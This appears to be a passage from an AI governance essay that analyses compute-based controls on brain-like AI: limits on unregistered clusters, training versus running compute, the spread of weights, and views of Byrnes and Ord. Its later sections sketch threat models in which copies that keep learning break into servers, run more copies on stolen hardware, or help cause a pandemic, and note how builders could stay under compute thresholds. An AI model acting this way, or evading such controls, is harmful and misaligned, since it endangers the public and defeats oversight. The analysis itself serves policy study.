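Limited memory could reduce the number of copies that 16 H100s can run. Together they have 1,280 GB, enough for only 12 copies if each needs its own 100 GB of weights. If Cannell is right that a brain-sized model needs about 1,000 GPUs, nobody could run even one copy without registering.

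The cluster that can run 158 copies can also train the AI. Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s partly because training on that many chips would be slow. They calculate that it would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, above which the draft requires approval for training, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the draft bans it. Training on twenty years of experience at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s takes 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, so the builder would need approval but could finish in about 46 days on hardware that nobody monitors. To make this run take two years as well, governments would have to lower the limit to one H100. Scher and colleagues consider a limit of eight, but expect enforcement to get harder as the limit falls.

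At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the same upbringing would take more than 12 years on 16 H100s, so the limit would do what they want.

The limit is better at preventing large numbers of copies. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, a million copies would need about 6,300 clusters of the maximum unregistered size, which would cost over $3 billion at 2025 prices. The draft also forbids owners from splitting a large cluster to avoid registration, or connecting small ones to work together. Someone might run a few such sites undetected, but probably not thousands.

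Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would be weak against a type of AI that needs far less compute, and they expect alternatives to today's methods to need far less. Ordinary progress would also weaken the limit, because the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year, according to an estimate they cite. At that rate, the limit would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training methods as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research, and governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers.

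### Running is harder to police than training

An inspector who finds a large cluster still has to work out what it is doing. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. Their draft mainly restricts training. They argue that governments should stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controls on running it would have to be more invasive.

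Inspectors could require cables between chips that are fast enough to run AI models but too slow to train them, since training today's models needs much faster connections than running them does. This might fail with brain-like copies, which keep learning as they work. If two sites sent each other 100 GB of weights every hour to merge what their copies had learned, each would send about 0.2 gigabits per second, which a good office internet connection can handle.

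If running a copy also trains it, though, laws that count training compute might eventually apply to it. A million copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each use 10²⁰ FLOP/s in total. If they merged what they learned into one model and regulators counted all their compute as training, the model would pass the EU threshold in 28 hours and the Californian one in 12 days. A hundred copies would take 32 years to reach even the EU threshold. California's law already counts compute that a developer uses to modify a model after the original training run, but nobody has tested how it would apply to an AI that learns continuously.

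### What if the weights spread?

Someone other than the small builder may run the large population of copies. If the weights take up 100 GB, anybody who obtains them can copy the file in about 13 minutes over a gigabit connection. An owner of 100,000 H100s could then run a million copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each. The owner might have bought the weights, stolen them or downloaded them from a builder who published them. In any of these cases, the size of the training cluster would be a poor guide to how many copies would soon be running.

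Ord argues that models become less attractive to steal when they need a lot of compute for each task, because the thief still has to pay to run them. That would help deter thieves if a copy needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but a copy that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s costs 28 cents an hour to run, which would deter nobody. Training costs only about $49,000, so stealing the weights would save the thief little money, but it would save a great deal of research. A published method could be nearly as useful as the weights to the owner of a large data centre.

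US export law does little to keep weights from spreading. The November rule formally removed an export control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government had already said it wouldn't enforce that control, which covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

As weights spread, governments have less reason to watch small builders and more reason to watch large data centres. A rule about what a data centre may run applies no matter where the model came from, and there are few enough large data centres that governments could inspect them all. But inspectors would need to recognise a forbidden model among thousands of permitted ones while respecting customers' privacy. They would also have little leverage if the data centre's owner were a government that wanted the copies for itself.

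### Byrnes's view that the ratio matters little

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that the two ratios of training to running compute differ by seven orders of magnitude, but claims that explaining the gap isn't particularly important for governing AI. The ratio determines how many copies the builder has on the first day. But the number of people who can afford to train the AI depends on the total training cost, and the number of copies the world's chips can run depends on how much compute each copy needs.

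Byrnes is much more interested in how much compute it takes to run an AI. If a human-level AI fits on a gaming PC, he expects that governments couldn't control the technology without something like totalitarian surveillance. By his count, about 130,000 RTX 4090s had been sold by early 2023, mostly to individuals. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, those cards could run about 100,000 copies in people's homes. MIRI's limit would leave nearly all of the cards unregistered.

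He also expects that once researchers have developed the new method, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train such an AI from scratch. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he concludes that knowing where all the giant data centres are and what they are running would help governments only slightly. He considers regulating the research even less realistic, because it consists of people experimenting with small models and publishing the results. He and the MIRI team agree that controlling chips isn't enough if training becomes this cheap, but they disagree about whether any government could control the ideas.

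Limits on the hardware used to run AI wouldn't reduce the number of actors, but they would keep each one from running many copies. If 10,000 builders each filled an unregistered cluster with 158 copies, there would be about 1.6 million copies in total, but the groups would have different owners and aims. That is less dangerous than one builder with 1.6 million copies that work together, unless 158 copies are enough to cause a disaster.

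Byrnes argues that one or a few AIs with John von Neumann's ability to do new science could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a new pandemic. He thinks this depends on how capable the AI is in absolute terms, not on whether somebody else has more copies. Large, responsible organisations might have far more powerful AIs, but he doubts they would use them to protect everyone else. He compares this with research that makes viruses more dangerous, which many capable people and institutions have failed to ban.

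A small group of copies becomes more dangerous over time if the copies keep learning. If 158 copies can pool what they learn, they gain another 158 years of experience in the year after training ends, without any new chips. A plot to release a pathogen would still need laboratories and materials, which governments can control in other ways. But a group this size might need no further resources to cause harms that take mostly thought and an internet connection, such as breaking into servers, and it could then run more copies on the stolen servers.

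### How much time would fewer copies buy?

The best argument for caring about the number of copies is that a small number gives other people time to react. Ord treats the number of copies at launch as key to governance because it determines how much the AI can change the world on the day it is ready.

But the delay he hopes for depends on AIs being expensive to run, so his argument applies to a brain-like AI only if its copies are too. If each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and revenue from the copies funds new ones, their number would double in about ten weeks. If each needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a hundred copies could become a million in two weeks to two months, provided customers and chips were available.

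Governments would probably need longer than that to set up controls from nothing. MIRI's draft allows 120 days just to register and consolidate the chips. The November export rule gives existing providers 90 days to get a licence, and the Chip Security Act would give officials up to a year to impose a tracking method. If copies were cheap to run, the delay would be useful only to governments that already had a register of large clusters and whose cloud companies already checked large orders.

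To react, governments would also have to know that the AI existed. A company that trains a frontier language model needs a data centre visible from space, whereas a brain-like AI might appear on a few rented servers. Ord recommends requiring developers to disclose what their most capable systems can do, including unreleased ones. Because this rule is based on ability, it would cover a small developer that every compute threshold misses, but it would depend on the developer's honesty or on a colleague willing to report the system.
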